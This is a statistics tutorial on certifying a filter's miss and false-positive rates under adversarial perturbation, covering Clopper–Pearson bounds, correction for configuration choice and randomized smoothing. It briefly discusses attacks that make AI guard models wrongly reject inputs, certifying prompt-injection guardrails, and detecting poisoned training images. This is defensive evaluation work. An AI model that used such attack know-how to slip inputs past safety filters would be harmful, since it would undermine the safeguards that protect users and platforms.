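# Finite-sample certificates for classifier error rates under adversarial perturbation, and the correction for choosing a configuration on the calibration data

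## What does a certificate on a classifier's error rates claim?

A finite-sample certificate for a classifier is an upper bound on how often the classifier errs, computed from a limited number of labelled examples and true with a stated probability. Such bounds matter most for classifiers that work as filters, such as spam detectors, malware scanners, and the guard models that screen what people send to an AI system. A filter can let a harmful input through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Some people alter their inputs to cause one of these errors, so an error rate measured on ordinary inputs may be far below the rate on altered inputs. A certificate can account for this if it specifies beforehand which alterations are possible.

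### An image filter and its error rates

Suppose a photo-sharing site runs a filter against prohibited images. The filter makes many copies of an uploaded image x, adds random noise to each, and runs a neural network on all of them. The share of copies that the network labels prohibited is the image's score, s(x). If the score reaches a threshold t, the filter flags the image and the site blocks it. This use of noise is called randomized smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that it limits how much a small change to the image can affect the outcome, and noted that the noise level trades robustness against accuracy. The site's operator therefore has to choose both a noise level and a threshold, and each such pair is a configuration. With 5 noise levels and 20 thresholds, there are K = 100 configurations.

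To judge them, the operator holds 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 permitted images that played no part in training. These 2,000 images are the calibration set. The prohibited ones are the attack examples and the permitted ones the benign examples, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. For a single configuration and a random image X, the two ordinary error rates are the false-negative rate (FNR, or miss rate) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

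FNR = P( s(X) < t | X is an attack example )

FPR = P( s(X) ≥ t | X is a benign example )

Each rate is computed from images of one class only, so it doesn't matter that half of the calibration images are prohibited, while the share among real uploads is probably tiny.

Now let an adversary alter the image. The perturbation set B(x) contains every version of x that the adversary can produce, including x itself. For the image filter it contains all images within a fixed distance of x, and a common choice is the ℓ2 distance: square the change in every pixel, add the squares, take the root. On the scale that Cohen and colleagues use, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, its whole range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Other kinds of input need other sets. For text, B(x) might hold every version with a few tokens inserted, an example that Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh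 and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, mention. The robust error rates are then

robust FNR = P( some x′ in B(X) has s(x′) < t | X is an attack example )

robust FPR = P( some x′ in B(X) has s(x′) ≥ t | X is a benign example )

A robust error rate counts an image as an error if any version of it in B(x) is misclassified, on the assumption that the adversary will find that version. Suppose a prohibited image scores 0.90 against a threshold of 0.70, but the lowest score in its perturbation set, its worst-case score, is 0.62. The image counts as a correct decision in the ordinary FNR and as a miss in the robust FNR. Because B(x) includes the unaltered image, a robust rate is never lower than the corresponding ordinary rate.

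Which of the four rates an operator needs to bound depends on who gains from an error. The image filter needs a bound on the robust FNR because someone uploading a prohibited image wants the filter to miss it. It also needs a bound on the FPR, but the ordinary rate is enough because someone uploading holiday photographs has no reason to get them blocked. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, argue that real attacks are often asymmetric in this way, with spam as their example, and they certify robustness for the sensitive class alone.

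Some attacks aim to cause false positives. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) listed them beside false-negative attacks, and Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, built one against guard models for images and text. Their adversary spreads harmless pictures with imperceptible changes, and when ordinary users submit those pictures, the guard model rejects their requests. The attack succeeded 84% of the time across four guard models. Detectors of watermarks (hidden marks that identify an image as AI-generated) face both kinds of attack, since one attacker may try to remove the mark from a generated image and another may try to forge it on a genuine one. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, therefore derive lower and upper bounds on each image's match with the true watermark under any change within the allowed distance. Resisting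 both kinds of attack leaves less room for a threshold, because the adversary can lower the scores of prohibited images and raise those of permitted ones.

### Two probabilities in one sentence

A certificate contains two small numbers, and they concern different things. The target α is the largest error rate that the user will accept on future inputs. The failure probability δ is the largest allowed chance that the calibration set was so unrepresentative that the certificate is false. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, put both into one condition. If R is the error rate of the configuration that a procedure returns, the procedure must satisfy

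P( R ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability runs over the random draw of the calibration examples. The user picks α and δ in advance; the same paper suggests 10% as a typical δ. Some targets are out of reach for a given classifier, and the procedure then has to abstain, which means that it returns no configuration at all.

A certificate for the image filter might read, "The robust false-negative rate is at most 2%, with 95% confidence." The 2% means that among future prohibited images from the same source, at most 2 in 100 on average have any version within the allowed distance that gets past the filter. The 95% confidence applies to the procedure, so if many operators each drew their own 1,000 prohibited images and followed the same steps, at most 5% of them would get a false certificate.

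A certificate needs the second number, δ, because even large calibration sets differ by chance. *FARE* (2026), a method for catching providers who swap one image generator for another, sets its threshold from 10,000 images with a nominal FPR of 0.5%. The true FPR still varies between calibration sets, with the central 95% of outcomes falling between 0.371% and 0.647%. Some methods control only the average error rate over calibration sets. Zargarbashi and colleagues give this kind of guarantee, and they point out that the error rate for a particular calibration set can exceed α. A certificate with a δ is stronger because it limits how often that happens.

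A 95% confidence level means that a filter whose error rate exceeds the certified limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, though it is often misread as meaning that 95% of certificates are true. Suppose 1,000 operators each test a different filter against a 2% limit on robust FNR, and 900 of the filters exceed that limit. Up to 5% of those, or 45 filters, may pass by luck. If 45 do, and 60 of the 100 good filters also pass, then 45 of the 105 certificates are false, about 43%, even though the guarantee holds. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which concerns control policies learned from recorded data, measured this effect by redrawing calibration sets thousands of times with δ = 0.1. On every task, fewer than 10% of draws produced a false certificate, as guaranteed. Among the draws that produced a certificate, however, the false share ranged from 7% to nearly all, and it was highest on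 tasks where fewer than one draw in twenty produced a certificate. When judging a certificate, it therefore helps to know how many filters failed before this one passed.

α limits the average miss rate over the whole population of attack examples, but people also misread it as a limit on the risk from each image or each kind of image. If 5% of prohibited images are drawings and the filter misses 40% of them, missed drawings alone account for the full 2% that α allows. The certificate can still be true even though the filter misses so many drawings. α also doesn't limit the success rate of an uploader who has found one version that gets through and sends it again every day.

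### What has to be true first

The calibration examples and the future examples must be independent draws from one distribution. For the image filter, this applies class by class: the 1,000 prohibited images must be a random sample of the prohibited images that people will try to upload, and likewise for the permitted ones. The training data can come from anywhere, as Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) observe in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, since the bound relies only on the match between calibration and later use. The altered images need not resemble the calibration images either, because only the original images have to be random draws, and B(x) covers the alterations. The assumption no longer holds if an adversary switches to a new kind of prohibited image.

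No calculation on the calibration set can confirm that this assumption holds. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of certified image classification, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. It calibrated on images from the training pool and evaluated on the official test set. These sources nominally share a distribution, but the paper concedes that its experiments cannot verify independent sampling.

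The labels must also be correct, because the bound is calculated from the filter's disagreements with them. If reviewers have marked some permitted images as prohibited, correctly allowing those images counts as a miss. If reviewers have overlooked the hardest prohibited images, those images are left out of the count and the bound is too low.

Finally, the classifier, including its noise level and threshold, must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. An operator who tries all 100 configurations on the calibration set and keeps the one that performs best breaks this condition. The plain bound would have been valid for any single configuration named in advance, but it does not automatically hold for one chosen this way.

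### Test scores, single-image certificates and population certificates

Reports on robust classifiers use similar words for different kinds of results. The simplest is a test-set score. If the filter misses 11 of 1,000 prohibited images, its score is 1.1%, which is only an estimate of its miss rate on new images. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated the effect of treating the observed error rate as the true one. They generated 1,000 data sets and, on each, chose the loosest threshold whose observed error rate was no more than 5%. Only about half of the classifiers had a true error rate below 5%.

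A robustness certificate for a single input covers one image and every version of it in B(x). As Zargarbashi and colleagues define it, an image with a certificate keeps the same predicted label throughout B(x), but an image without one may also do so, because the method may have been too weak to prove it. The stable label can still be wrong, so a prohibited image that the filter passes in every version can have a sound certificate. An operator can compute these certificates on live uploads, although with randomized smoothing each may take about 2,000 runs of the network.

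A population certificate bounds an error rate over all future images of a class. The operator computes it once, before deployment, and it doesn't guarantee the result for any particular upload. It can be built from single-image certificates, but only with an allowance for sampling error. Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against changes of ℓ2 size below 0.5. That figure is the share of test images on which their classifier was both correct and provably stable, so it is still a test-set score. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) allows for sampling error under random perturbations by subtracting a margin from the share of calibration examples that hold an individual certificate, then reducing the result to account for the failures that each individual guarantee permits. With 1,000 examples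 and 95% confidence, the margin in its formula is about 4.3 percentage points. That is too large to certify an error rate of 2%, but exact calculations for yes-or-no errors give much tighter bounds.

Even a genuine population certificate may not cover all of B(x). *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) certifies error rates under named attack algorithms, over a finite list of settings for each. This bounds the error rates under those algorithms, but a better algorithm could find versions that cause errors and that they miss. The robust FNR accounts for every version in B(x), whether or not an attack finds it.

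### Where the idea comes from

The statistics are much older than the classifiers. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson published exact confidence limits for a probability, computed from a count of outcomes in independent trials. Tolerance regions, developed in the 1940s, are sets that contain a chosen share of a population with high probability, so they already have the two-number form of α and δ. Neyman–Pearson classification caps one type of error and minimizes the other; Tong and colleagues gave a rule for choosing the threshold that works with any scoring classifier and keeps the chance of exceeding the cap below δ. Bates and colleagues extended tolerance regions to many other losses, provided the loss moves in one direction as the setting changes. *Learn then Test*, first circulated in 2021, dropped that condition by treating each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test. *Risk-Certified Prompt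 Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language-model guardrails, certifying the missed-attack rate of a model that blocks or allows requests according to its system prompt (its standing written instructions). A configuration there is a whole prompt, with no threshold to adjust. For prompt injection, attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, the targets were 10%, 20% and 30% missed attacks with δ = 10%, far looser than the image filter's 2%. Even so, the simpler procedure, which chose from a fixed pool of 20 prompts, had to abstain in four of twelve settings.

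## How do held-out examples bound the error rates of one fixed classifier?

Suppose the operator of the image filter chooses one noise level and a threshold of 0.70 before looking at any calibration image. The filter then processes the 1,000 prohibited images, unaltered, and misses 12. The observed FNR is 1.2%, but the true FNR may be higher. The operator needs an upper bound that falls below the true FNR for at most 5% of calibration sets.

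### From a count of misses to an upper bound

Call the filter's true FNR p. Each calibration image is an independent draw, and the filter does not change from one image to the next, so every image has the same probability p of being a miss. The number of misses K among n images therefore behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. It has a binomial distribution:

P( K = j ) = C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j)

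Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j images out of n. The filter's random noise doesn't invalidate this model if the filter draws new noise for each image, since p then averages over the noise as well. Near-duplicate images are a problem, however. If the 1,000 images were ten crops each of 100 photographs, crops of the same photograph would tend to be missed together, and the formula would overstate the evidence.

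The operator doesn't know p, but can take any candidate value and calculate how often a filter with that miss rate would miss 12 or fewer of 1,000 images.

| Assumed true miss rate | Chance of 12 or fewer misses in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 79% |
| 1.5% | 27% |
| 1.94% | 5% |
| 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 2.5% | 0.3% |

A true rate of 1.5% is quite compatible with 12 misses. A true rate of 2.5% is hard to believe, because such a filter would do this well only about 3 times in 1,000. The operator rules out every rate that gives so few misses a chance below δ = 5%. The largest rate left is 1.94%, and this is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. For k observed misses,

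U(k) = the largest p for which P( Bin(n, p) ≤ k ) ≥ δ

where Bin(n, p) stands for a binomial count.

The bound is too low only if the operator has ruled out the true rate. That happens only if the number of misses is one of the low counts that together have probability below δ for a filter with the true rate. So the chance of a false bound is below δ, whatever the true rate is. The argument uses no approximation and works for any n.

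Statisticians call the bound exact for that reason, although its real confidence level is usually somewhat above the nominal one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) make this point about the same formula in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. The two levels differ because misses come in whole numbers. With 13 misses the bound would be 2.06%, so a filter meets a 2% target only with 12 or fewer. A filter whose true rate is just above 2% passes in about 3.8% of calibration sets. Allowing a 13th miss would raise this to 6.4%, which exceeds δ.

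According to the same table, a filter with a true miss rate of 1.5%, which meets the 2% target, would earn the certificate in only 27% of calibration sets. A filter with a true miss rate of 1.0% would earn it in 79%.

### The formula that software uses

Nobody needs to search through candidate rates by hand, because the bound is a quantile of a standard distribution:

U(k) = the (1 − δ) quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

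The beta distribution describes a random proportion between 0 and 1. Suppose we draw n random numbers uniformly between 0 and 1. The number that fall below p has a binomial distribution, just like the count of misses. At most k fall below p when the (k + 1)th smallest lies above p, and the (k + 1)th smallest has the distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k). So the binomial probability of k or fewer misses equals the probability that this beta variable exceeds p. The value of p that makes this probability equal δ is the 1 − δ quantile of the beta distribution. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) uses the same identity to connect two families of guarantees that looked unrelated.

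For the image filter, the bound is the 95% quantile of Beta(13, 988), or 1.94%. If the filter misses every image, k equals n and the bound is 1.

### When the filter misses nothing

With no misses the calculation fits on one line. A filter with miss rate p catches all n images with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives

U(0) = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.30%, so a filter with a perfect score on 1,000 images may still have a miss rate of 3 in 1,000. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) applies the bound to a different error, the share of inputs on which a simple model does unacceptably worse than the complex one it replaces. With no such failures in 300 calibration examples and δ = 0.10, its bound is 0.76%.

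The formula also gives the number of examples that an operator must collect. To certify a target α without a single miss, n has to satisfy (1 − α)^n ≤ δ, or

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln( 1/(1 − α) )

For small α the denominator is close to α, and for δ = 0.05 the numerator is 2.996. So n is roughly 3/α, and the bound after n examples without a miss is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The middle column below gives the exact sample sizes, as tabulated by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari. The right-hand column gives the sizes that Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound, would require for the same targets.

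| Target | Examples needed, no misses, 95% confidence | The same with Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 2% | 149 | 3,745 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 59,915 |

These sizes are for one configuration, and several candidates need more examples. They are also minimums, because they allow no misses. For a 1% target, allowing one miss raises the number of examples from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 examples without a miss. The operator must set the number of examples and the number of misses allowed in advance, because collecting more images after each miss and recomputing the same bound until it falls below the target voids the guarantee.

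### Why Hoeffding's inequality is so much looser

Hoeffding's inequality is the bound that many papers on machine learning reach for first. For an observed error rate k/n it gives

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, the square root is 3.87 percentage points. Twelve misses then give a bound of 5.07% instead of 1.94%. No misses give 3.87% instead of 0.30%, so a filter with a perfect score could not meet a 2% target. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari report a similar gap for 300 examples without an error and a failure probability of 2.5%. The exact bound is 1.22%, while Hoeffding's margin alone is 7.84%.

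Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it does not depend on the observed error rate. An observed rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of √( p(1 − p)/n ), which is largest at p = 50%. For 1,000 images, it is 1.6 percentage points at p = 50% and only 0.34 points at p = 1.2%. Hoeffding's margin has to be wide enough for p = 50%, and it is just as wide at p = 1.2%. For rare errors, it also shrinks more slowly than the exact bound's margin as data accumulate. Halving the target doubles the number of error-free examples that the exact bound requires but quadruples the number that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

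Hoeffding's inequality applies to any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1, including graded losses such as the fraction of a document that a detector gets wrong, whereas a binomial bound needs yes-or-no outcomes. The image filter's operator doesn't benefit from this generality, because each image is either missed or not.

### Each class needs its own examples

The FPR certificate uses the same formula on the 1,000 permitted images. If the filter wrongly flags 30 of them, the upper bound on the FPR is about 4.0%. Pooling the two counts would bound the error rate only for a mixture that is half prohibited and half permitted, which no real stream of uploads resembles. Each certificate has a 5% chance of being false. An operator who wants 95% confidence that both hold can allow a 2.5% chance for each, which raises the FNR bound for 12 misses from 1.94% to 2.09%.

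Only attack examples tighten the FNR bound, and they are often scarce. If 1% of uploads are prohibited, reviewers who label 10,000 randomly chosen uploads will find around 100 prohibited images. Even if the filter catches all 100, the bound on its FNR is 2.95%, while the 9,900 permitted images could support an FPR bound of 0.03%. The operator could not know in advance how many prohibited images would turn up, but Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the bound stays valid when the number of attack examples is random, provided that the count of misses is binomial once that number is known.

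It is tempting to avoid the scarcity by certifying a different quantity, the share of all uploads that are both prohibited and missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call this the missed mass. If π is the share of uploads that are prohibited, then

missed mass = π × FNR

A random sample of all uploads bounds the missed mass easily, since every sampled upload counts towards n. But a small missed mass may reflect only the rarity of attacks. In their example, 1% of items are relevant (here, prohibited), so even a filter that flags nothing has a missed mass of 1%. An audit certifies a missed mass of at most 0.5%. Dividing by π, the 1% share, gives an FNR of at most 50%, so the filter could be letting through half of all prohibited images.

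To certify an FNR of 2% this way, the operator would have to show that the missed mass is at most 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 random uploads with no misses. That sample would contain about 150 prohibited images, close to the 149 that the direct method requires. Dividing by π also requires a reliable lower limit on π, because overestimating how common prohibited images are makes the FNR bound too low.

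### Labels from blocked images cannot bound the misses

Labels for images that the filter has blocked can't certify an FNR, although sites often have plenty of them because moderators review blocked images and users appeal. The certificate requires a random sample of all prohibited images, including those the filter misses. If the operator took the 1,000 prohibited images from the filter's own past blocks, the filter would catch all of them again (apart from changes in the random noise), and the formula would return a meaningless bound of 0.30%.

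Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels for flagged items alone cannot give a useful bound on missed items, whatever the calculation. They study searches in which a first stage picks items for human review, as in legal discovery, and nobody sees the rest. Their proof compares two possible worlds in which the flagged items have the same true labels. In the first, the unflagged items have their real labels, and in the second, every unflagged item is relevant. Someone who sees labels only for flagged items receives identical data in both worlds and must report the same bound. To be valid in the second world, the bound on missed mass must be at least the whole unflagged share, with probability at least 1 − δ. So if the image filter flags 1% of uploads, the best certificate available from reviewed blocks, however many there are, is that at most 99% of uploads are missed prohibited images.

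The remedy is to label a random sample of what the filter let through. In a worked example in the same paper, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers label 300 of the remaining 70,000 and find none relevant. With δ = 0.025, at most 1.22% of the 70,000 are relevant, or about 856 sentences. An exact calculation for sampling without replacement lowers this limit to 853. One relevant sentence in the sample would have raised the limit to 1,287, and two would have raised it to 1,668.

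Converting such a count into an FNR also requires the number of attacks the filter caught. Suppose the image filter blocks 1,000 of 100,000 uploads, and moderators confirm that 900 of those were prohibited. Reviewers then label 3,000 of the 99,000 uploads that got through and find none prohibited. With 95% confidence, the filter missed at most 98 prohibited images, so the FNR for this batch is at most 98/(900 + 98), or 9.8%. To show that the FNR is at most 2%, the reviewers would have to rule out 19 or more misses, which would require labeling about 14,400 of the passed uploads and finding none prohibited.

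A smarter way of picking images to label would not help much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a minimum for the number of labels. Let N₀ be the number of unflagged items, and suppose an audit has to rule out m or more misses among them. It may wrongly do so with probability at most δ, and when there are in fact no misses it must succeed with probability at least 1 − β. Then, when there are no misses, the expected number of unflagged items that it labels is at least

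(1 − β − δ) N₀ / m

In the proof, m attacks are hidden at random among the unflagged items. An audit that labels T of these items finds at least one attack with probability at most mT/N₀. If it finds none, its labels match those from a clean collection, so it passes the filter just as it would there. The probability of wrongly passing the filter can stay below δ only if T is large. For the photo site, with β = 0.10, the minimum is about 4,400 labels. The simple random sample needs 14,400, a little over three times as many, and the ratio barely depends on the size of the collection.

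The minimum applies even when an audit chooses each item based on the previous labels and the labels of flagged items don't count toward the total. It assumes the guarantee must hold wherever the misses lie. An operator who assumes that missed images score just below the threshold could sample there and label far fewer images, but the certificate would depend on that assumption. The assumption is a poor one for adversarial inputs, because a completely successful attack gives a prohibited image a very low score.

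### Most calibration sets, or the average one?

Conformal prediction, a popular family of methods that set a cut-off from ranked calibration scores, usually controls only the average error rate over calibration sets, whereas a certificate with a δ gives a high-probability guarantee. If R is the error rate that results from a particular calibration set, the average guarantee is E[ R ] ≤ α, so low error rates from some sets can offset high ones from others. Hulsman shows that under the standard conformal procedure, if no two scores are tied, R follows a beta distribution that depends only on n and α. For example, if the operator uses the 1,000 permitted images to set a threshold with an average FPR of 5%, R follows Beta(50, 951). Its mean is just under 5%, as the guarantee requires, but about 48% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose true FPR is above 5%.

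Reducing that 48% to 5% requires a stricter threshold that wrongly flags at most 38 of the 1,000 calibration images, instead of the 49 that the average guarantee allows. Hulsman also shows that the high-probability guarantee always implies an average guarantee at level α + δ − αδ. When α and δ are both 5%, the average error rate is at most 9.75%, and it is much lower for the standard procedure.

The appropriate guarantee depends on how often someone calibrates. A company that sets thresholds for hundreds of separate filters may reasonably care about the average error rate across them. The photo site has only one filter and one calibration set, so if that set is unrepresentative, there are no others to offset the error. Uddin and colleagues choose the high-probability form for this reason.

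The two are easy to confuse. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, look for poisoned training images, which contain a pattern planted by an attacker to make the trained model give a chosen answer. Their detector adds random noise to each image and scores it by how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Predictions for poisoned images tend to change unusually little, so the detector flags any image whose score is at or below a cut-off taken from n clean calibration images. Their theorem bounds the false positive rate by α + 1/(n + 1), and they state it for the given calibration set, without allowing for the chance that this set is unrepresentative.

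Lin and colleagues tested the bound on 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10. They drew between 100 and 600 of them for calibration and measured the FPR on the rest, repeated this 300 times for each setting, and reported the 95th percentile FPR. With α = 5% and n = 100, the reported figures range from 4.0% to 5.5%, below the theoretical limit of 6.0%. Every other setting also stays within its limit, and they take these results as confirmation of the bound.

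Those percentiles are hard to reconcile with Hulsman's distribution. If the cut-off is at the rank the paper specifies and no scores are tied, the FPR should exceed 6% for about 44% of calibration sets of 100 images, and its 95th percentile should be around 10%. The reported figures look more like averages. The check therefore supports the claim that the FPR is about right on average, but it is weak evidence that the limit holds for nearly every calibration set.

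In the paper's main detection experiments, also with α = 5% and n = 100, the FPR reached about 30% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on TinyImageNet, another image collection. A mismatch between the calibration images and the inspected ones is a more likely cause than an unlucky calibration set, which is implausible because, by the same distribution, even a 15% FPR would occur less than once in 500 sets. The detector's model trains on the images it later inspects, which may make its predictions more stable on them than on the held-out calibration images, and the detector flags stable images. In the 300-repetition check, by contrast, the calibration and evaluation images matched by construction because they came from the same pool of 1,000.

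## How is an adversary's best perturbation counted on each example?

The 12 misses in the earlier calculation came from unaltered images, so they bound only the ordinary FNR. For the robust FNR, a prohibited image x counts as one miss if at least one version in B(x) gets past the filter. The outcomes are as independent as the images, and each image is a miss with the same probability, the robust FNR, so the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the new count unchanged. If another 20 of the 1,000 images have a version that gets through, the count rises to 32 and the bound to 4.3%.

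The image's worst-case score, written m(x), settles the question: x is a robust miss exactly when m(x) is below t. The operator can compute m(x) once for each noise level and compare it with all 20 thresholds. (A bound on the robust FPR would use the highest score in B(x) for each permitted image.)

Finding m(x) is the hard part because B(x) is a ball in a space with many dimensions, about 150,000 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Exact methods translate the network into a large system of constraints and use a solver to decide whether any point in the ball changes the outcome. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2019, none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values that a network computes), and even those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could represent. For larger networks, the operator has to accept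 a count that may be wrong, but the certificate stays valid as long as the count is never too low.

### Searches undercount and proofs overcount

An operator can look for robust misses by attacking the filter. A common attack, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in small steps that lower the score and pulls the image back into B(x) whenever a step leaves it. If the search finds a version that gets through, the image is certainly a robust miss, but such a version may exist even if the search finds none. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 images are vulnerable and the search breaks only 12 of them. The operator would report a bound of 1.94%, while the correct bound is 7.4%. The 1.94% bound is valid only for the miss rate against that particular search, with settings fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had seemed robust in such tests.

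An attack can still save the operator work. If it breaks 13 of the 1,000 images, the bound on the robust FNR is above 2%, so even a better method of proof cannot produce a 2% certificate from these images.

A sound verifier makes the opposite mistake. Its proofs of safety are always right, but it may fail to find one for a safe image. The operator counts every image without a proof as a miss. This count is at least as large as the true one, so the certificate is valid, though it may be too loose to use. If the verifier finds no proof for 150 images, the bound is 17%, even if only 12 of them are vulnerable.

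Many proofs rest on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. If L is such a constant for the score and r is the radius of B(x), then

m(x) ≥ s(x) − L r

With r = 0.5 and L = 0.3, an image that scores 0.90 can't fall below 0.75, so it is safe at a threshold of 0.70. With L = 1, the same calculation guarantees only 0.40, so the image counts as a miss. The known constants for ordinary networks are far too large. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as vacuous. Researchers can design networks with a small known constant, but these networks lose some accuracy. In a comparison that Zargarbashi and colleagues compiled for ImageNet, with changes of ℓ2 size up to 0.14, the best method that needs no random sampling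 was provably correct on 41% of images. Randomized smoothing reached 56% with an older network but needed 2,000 runs per image.

If the adversary has only a short list of options, the operator can try them all. Suppose B(x) contains the original image and 50 fixed edits, such as crops, mirror images and recompressed copies. The filter then needs 51,000 runs for the 1,000 images, and the answer for each image is exact. Those runs are still only 1,000 independent trials, because versions of the same image tend to succeed or fail together. If 12 images have one bad edit each, counting edits separately gives 12 misses in 50,000 and a bound of 0.04%. But an adversary who knows which edit works gets 12 of the 1,000 images through, so the correct bound is 1.94%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer stress-test certificates against perturbation mechanisms that the auditor declares beforehand, so these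 certificates don't cover undeclared edits.

### Why the adversary's options need no correction

The adversary can choose from infinitely many versions of each image in the ball B(x), but the bound needs no correction for this choice. An image counts as safe only if every version fails to get through, so additional versions can only raise the count of misses. An operator choosing among 100 configurations does need a correction, because a single lucky result is enough for a bad filter to pass.

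The same logic applies to the settings of an attack, such as its step size and number of steps. In PROSAC, Feng and colleagues test the hypothesis that at least one setting in a finite list has an error rate above α. For each setting, they compute a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of seeing so few successful attacks if the true rate were above α. They declare the model safe only if the largest p-value is below the allowed failure probability. Suppose the model is unsafe because setting 37 has a true rate above α. The model passes only if every setting has a small p-value, including setting 37, so the probability that it passes is at most the allowed failure probability, however long the list is.

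Feng and colleagues tested nine image classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images, with α = 10% and a failure probability of 5%. An exact binomial test would pass a model with up to 84 successful attacks at its worst setting. Their formula, which comes from work on graded losses, allows up to 80. Running an attack at every setting is slow, so they search for the largest p-value with Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far. Since the search may miss the maximum, their theorem requires a cut-off stricter than 5%. In one check with 100 settings, the search settled on a p-value above the true maximum, which is a conservative error.

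PROSAC bounds the average success rate of the worst single setting, which can be much lower than the robust error rate. Suppose setting A gets 12 of the 1,000 prohibited images past the filter and setting B gets 12 different ones past it. Each setting has an observed rate of 1.2%. An adversary who picks the better setting for each image gets 24 through, which raises the bound from 1.94% to 3.4%. In general,

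largest average over settings ≤ average of the per-image worst cases

An operator who has already run all the settings can bound the right-hand side without further runs by counting an image as a miss if any setting succeeds on it. PROSAC's error rate also leaves out images that the model misclassifies before any attack, whereas the robust FNR includes them.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

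Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size or design. The noise that the filter adds to each copy is Gaussian, an independent normal random number for every pixel value, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. Let p be the share of copies that the network would label prohibited if the filter could make unlimited copies. That share is the image's ideal score. Cohen and colleagues' proof shows that for any alteration of ℓ2 size r or less, the ideal score is at least

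Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose an image has an ideal score of 0.90, with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, subtracting r/σ = 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) = 0.61. No alteration within distance r can push the ideal score below 0.61.

For a fixed alteration δ, the proof considers every possible network that labels a share p of the noisy copies of x as prohibited, and finds the one whose share falls furthest when the image moves by δ. This network splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and labels everything on the near side prohibited. Along the direction of δ, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the image by r brings it that much closer to the boundary, which gives the formula. Real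 networks have more complicated boundaries, so their scores usually fall less. But no one can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the flat-boundary network has the same vote share.

Solving for the distance gives the radius within which the ideal score stays at or above the threshold:

radius = σ ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t) )

For a simple majority vote, t is one half, so Φ⁻¹(t) is zero and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p). The photo site's threshold of 0.70 requires a higher score for the same distance. The table shows the ideal score a prohibited image needs so that no alteration within a distance of 0.5 can get it through, and the ordinary accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet at the same noise levels.

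| Noise level σ | Ideal score needed for radius 0.5 at threshold 0.70 | Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 93.6% | 57% |
| 1.00 | 84.7% | 44% |

More noise lowers the score an image needs to be certified at a given radius, but it also reduces accuracy, so the best noise level depends on the radius. Of the levels Cohen and colleagues tried, 0.25 certified the most ImageNet images at radius 0.5, and 1.00 certified the most at radius 3.0.

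The filter can't make unlimited copies, so the operator has to estimate p. Suppose the network labels 970 of 1,000 noisy copies of one image as prohibited. Because the copies are independent draws, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a lower bound on p. If the bound may fail with probability a = 0.1%, it is 94.9%. At σ = 0.5, certification requires 93.6%, so the image is certified. If only 950 copies were labeled prohibited, the image would count as a miss. Some images whose true p is above 93.6% will also count as misses, so the method overcounts misses, except with the small probability a that the bound fails.

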